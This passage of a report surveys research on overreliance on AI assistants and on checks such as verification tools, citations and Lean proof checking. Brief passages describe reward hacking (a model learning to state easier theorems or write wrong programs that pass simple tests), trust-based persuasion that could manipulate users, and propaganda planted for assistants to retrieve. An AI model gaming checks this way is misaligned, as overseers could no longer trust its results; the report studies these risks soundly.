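The groups may also have differed at the moments the researchers compared. People were randomly assigned to groups, but an explanation on one problem can change how much a person trusts the AI on the next, so the people who still had low trust later on could differ between groups. Someone who distrusted the AI throughout also counted many times in the low-trust results. When the researchers averaged the results by person instead, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough cases to include.

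In a final test, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and half of them had the adaptive version. At moments of low or high trust, discrimination rose from about 17 points to about 32, and accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. The model answered each question ten times and gave its most common answer. If the user's trust was high, it also showed the reasoning behind one of the minority answers as a counterargument. It could therefore show counterarguments only when its ten answers differed, whereas GPT-4o had written them for right and wrong answers alike.

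Choosing arguments by how much the user trusts the assistant also raises an ethical problem. Two people could ask the same question and receive opposite arguments about the same answer, without either knowing why. The researchers warn that a developer could use such a system to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

An everyday assistant would also have to find out how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of estimating this from the earlier problems, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of the five reliably identified moments of low or high trust. People in the experiments also learned the correct answer after every problem, while most users of a chat assistant don't. Without a better estimate, an assistant would have to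 ask for a trust rating after each answer, adding another interruption.

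## Sources, verification tools and proof checkers

A source, a fact-checking tool or a proof checker can give people something outside the conversation to test an answer against. A counterargument or a pause can make them reconsider the answer, but provides no such outside check. In an experiment, it is easy to confuse whether a check works with whether people use it.

### Offering a check and using it

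The Penn State experiment that found people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when it is wrong, also tested a verification tool. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, asked 477 American adults to try what they thought was a new health assistant. Each participant sent one of several sample prompts, and the assistant replied with false information. According to McVerry, one false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The Russian online newspaper Век (2026), in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, reports that everyone saw the same prepared conversation, with the false claims on screen for about eight seconds.

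In one version, the assistant greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. The other version did none of this. Participants also had one of four verification options: no tool, a visual cue that checked nothing, a button they had to click before going on, or an optional button. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a "check this information" button that did not work.

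People apparently trusted the conversational version more because it seemed less cold and mechanical. They did not think it was more accurate or objective. In an earlier conference abstract, with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to social presence, the sense of dealing with another person. The effect on trust is therefore better established than the reason for it.

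The cue made almost no difference to trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Those people rated the information as much less credible. When clicking was optional, 61 of 122 people clicked.

The group required to click the button gives a better measure of the tool's effect, because everyone in it used the tool. Among people who had a choice, those who clicked may already have had doubts, so comparing them with those who didn't would attribute some of that doubt to the tool. To estimate what an optional button would achieve, a developer would need the average over all 122 people, including those who ignored it. If using the tool lowered someone's rating of a false claim by 2 points and half of people used it, offering it would lower the average rating by about 1 point. An optional button may also fail to help the people who need it most, since those who trusted chatbots more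 checked less in the study by Yazan and colleagues.

It is hard to say whether the figure would be higher or lower than half in everyday use. The button was in plain view and some of the claims were absurd, which should have encouraged people to check, but nobody in the experiment had to act on the advice.

The assistant's information was false in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether the tool helped people tell true answers from false ones. A tool that marked every answer as false would have looked just as good. Testing whether people use a tool's verdicts well would require true answers too, and preferably some cases where the tool is mistaken. A verdict is also a grounded check only if the tool consults something other than the assistant. If a second model approves the answer after only reading it, the user still has no evidence that the answer is correct.

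Yazan and colleagues varied both whether the chatbot was right and whether its style was warm or neutral. The warm chatbot began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm (p = .03). The researchers stress that warmth had a significant effect only for wrong answers, but the estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance (p = .057), so warmth may simply have made people more inclined to agree. It had no clear effect on whether they checked the answers.

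The same study suggests that people are poor at choosing which answers to check. They were about as likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They did look further when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but that belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Checking in ordinary use

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 real conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Each conversation went back and forth several times. A Claude model classified whether the user had done any of 11 things, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

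In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a program, a document or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the rest. For example, the share who specified a format was 14.5 percentage points higher. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points). The drop in fact-checking amounts to about 45 of the 1,209 conversations, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large.

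Users questioned Claude's reasoning less often when it produced something finished, which is surprising because they also revised the work more often. Conversations with revisions were 5.6 times as likely to include such questions, so if nothing else had differed, questioning should have been about 9% more common when Claude produced something finished.

Anthropic offers several explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's layout. Or users may check the work outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or sending the draft to a colleague.

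The last possibility makes the index a doubtful measure of overreliance. Running a program is a grounded check, but the classifier can't detect it unless the user mentions it in the chat. Users also count as more careful if they ask Claude for its rationale, even though they receive only another explanation. The drop in fact-checking is the more relevant of the two results. It is probably more informative for documents than for programs, which people usually have to run anyway. The sample also excludes people who asked one question, read the answer and left, although most of the experiments resemble that situation.

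Surveys can cover checks made outside the chat, but they depend on people's memory. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice, so at least 18 followed it without cross-checking. Both cross-checking and following advice were less common for chatbots than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People may have checked chatbots less partly because they acted on them less. Among all respondents who said how they validated online health information, the most common method was asking a health professional.

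People rarely click the links in AI search answers, so the links rarely serve as a check. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb reported the results that year in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When a results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. The gap between 8% and 15% may be partly due to the kinds of search that produce a summary. People who didn't click may not have believed the summary, or even read it.

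Effort seems to be part of the reason. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) found, in interviews and a survey of 1,000 people, that people verify AI answers selectively. They considered sources crucial but worried about how reliable they were and how much work checking them would take. In an experiment with 5,151 people, showing sources or the model's confidence changed first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Most users of a chat assistant never learn this, so they act on their first impression.

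### When a source supports an answer

A reader who opens a cited link still has to check that the page supports the answer. Suppose an assistant answers that the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* has a crocodile on its bow, and links to a page about the comics. The page may exist and describe the pirates at length without mentioning the figurehead. People trust answers more when they come with citations, even random ones, so such a link may be worse than none for a reader who doesn't open it.

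*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) was an early study of whether citations support the answers they appear in. Human judges examined answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The two measures differ because only the first counts sentences without citations. An answer with ten factual sentences and a single accurate citation would score 10% on the first and 100% on the second. The systems whose answers seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, although four systems are too few to establish a pattern.

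None of those systems is a guide to current products, but a later one had the same fault. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues found that even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of the individual statements in its medical answers were not supported by the sources it cited.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) summarizes another audit, published that year in the journal *BMJ Open*, which tested chatbots on health questions. The researchers also had the chatbots list ten scientific papers to support their answers. According to the Miami Herald, the chatbots gave full and correct details only about 40% of the time, and none got a whole list right. The researchers ran the tests in February 2025 and designed many of the questions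 to draw out bad advice, so today's assistants may do better in normal use.

The 40% figure also can't be compared directly with the results on support. A reference with the wrong year may still lead to a study that backs the claim, and a fully correct one may lead to a study that doesn't. Listing references is also harder for a chatbot than linking to pages it has just found, because it may have to reconstruct the details from memory. A reader can quickly find out that a reference does not exist, but may have to read a real paper to find out that it does not support the answer.

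A source that supports the assistant's answer may still be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes concern that propagandists are flooding the web with material for AI systems to retrieve, and cites evidence that Russian disinformation has reached Western assistants this way. An assistant that repeats such a page and links to it has cited its source accurately. A second page is a useful check only if it did not copy the first, and readers can't always tell whether it did.

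Notes attached to an answer can spare readers some of the work of checking it. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question, one of higher quality than the other. People said which they trusted more, then chose again after seeing notes about the answers. Some notes listed supporting passages, some linked each statement to a passage, and others described how much of the topic the answer covered. Answers drawn from the model's memory alone carried a note that they had no traceable source.

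The notes raised the number of times people chose the better answer from 84 to 165 out of 300. But every note was true, and the notes more or less identified the weaker answer, so the experiment shows that people heed accurate labels, not that they would notice a false one. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 pairs of judgements.

The participants' comments show what influenced their choices besides the labels. Some people preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others ignored sources on matters of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. That seems reasonable, since a source can show that critics liked a film but not that the reader will.

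### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a check can be far stronger than any citation. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. A proof with a missing step fails this test, even if its tone is confident and its conclusion sounds plausible.

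One example is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026 and translated it into Lean the next day. OpenAI published the proof in both prose and Lean on 26 October, and describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematicians can read the prose to learn why the conjecture is true. They don't have to rule out every possible error in it to know that the conjecture is true, because Lean's kernel has checked the formal version.

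Lean's kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original question. For the local smoothing conjecture, a person has to read the Lean theorem and the definitions it uses, and confirm that they describe the right kind of wave, the right measure of focusing and all the cases in the original problem. A theorem that covered only some of the cases could have a valid proof without settling the conjecture.

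The sourdough question from the beginning of this report shows how a statement can go wrong. Let *s*(*n*) be the size of the starter on day *n*, and suppose that it doubles every day, so that *s*(*n* + 1) = 2*s*(*n*). Someone who wants to defend the wrong answer, day 5, could try to prove this statement:

There is a starter that doubles every day and for which *s*(5) = *s*(10)/2.

This statement is true and has a short proof, which uses a starter whose size is always zero. Twice zero is zero, so the starter doubles every day, and half of zero is zero, so its size on day 5 is half its size on day 10. The kernel would accept the proof because the statement doesn't require the starter's size to be greater than zero.

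Adding the condition *s*(0) > 0 removes the trick. The starter doubles five times between day 5 and day 10, so *s*(10) = 32*s*(5). That means *s*(5) can be half of *s*(10) only if *s*(5) is zero, which the new condition rules out. The statement to prove is now that *d* must be 9 if a starter has a positive size, doubles every day and satisfies *s*(*d*) = *s*(10)/2. A reader who wants to rely on the result has to read that statement closely but can skip the proof.

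Some of Lean's conventions make its statements harder for a newcomer to read. By default, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 when both are natural numbers. These conventions don't make the logic inconsistent, but a statement that uses them carelessly may not mean what it appears to mean. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof. It displays a warning when this happens, and a user can find any such gap by listing the axioms behind the theorem.

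A further precaution is to fix the theorem's statement before the model looks for a proof. If developers let a model choose the wording and rewarded it for any theorem the kernel accepts, it could learn to state something easier than the question. The kernel would accept a valid proof of this wrong theorem, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated. Wen and colleagues' programming model similarly learned to write wrong programs that passed the two simplest tests.

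A proof checker greatly reduces the work of verification but doesn't eliminate it. For a long proof, a reader may be able to replace weeks of work with a careful check of one statement and its definitions. Only someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language can do that check. Everyone else has to trust that such a person has done it, but that takes much less trust than accepting the whole proof.

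Programs can have proofs of this kind too, if someone first writes a specification of exactly what the program should do. A proof can then cover every input the specification allows, not just the inputs someone has tested. Nobody writes such a specification for most everyday code, so the practical check is still to run a few well-chosen tests.

Outside mathematics and programming, a formal proof can at most establish what follows from some assumptions. Lean can confirm that a starter that doubles daily was half its day-10 size on day 9, but someone has to measure the starter to find out whether it really doubles. Whether ginger treats cancer depends on the results of clinical trials, which can't be derived from definitions. Forecasts, such as whether a student will pass a course, have no decisive check until the outcome is known. Decisions, such as whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's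 time or whether to take a new job, may never have one.
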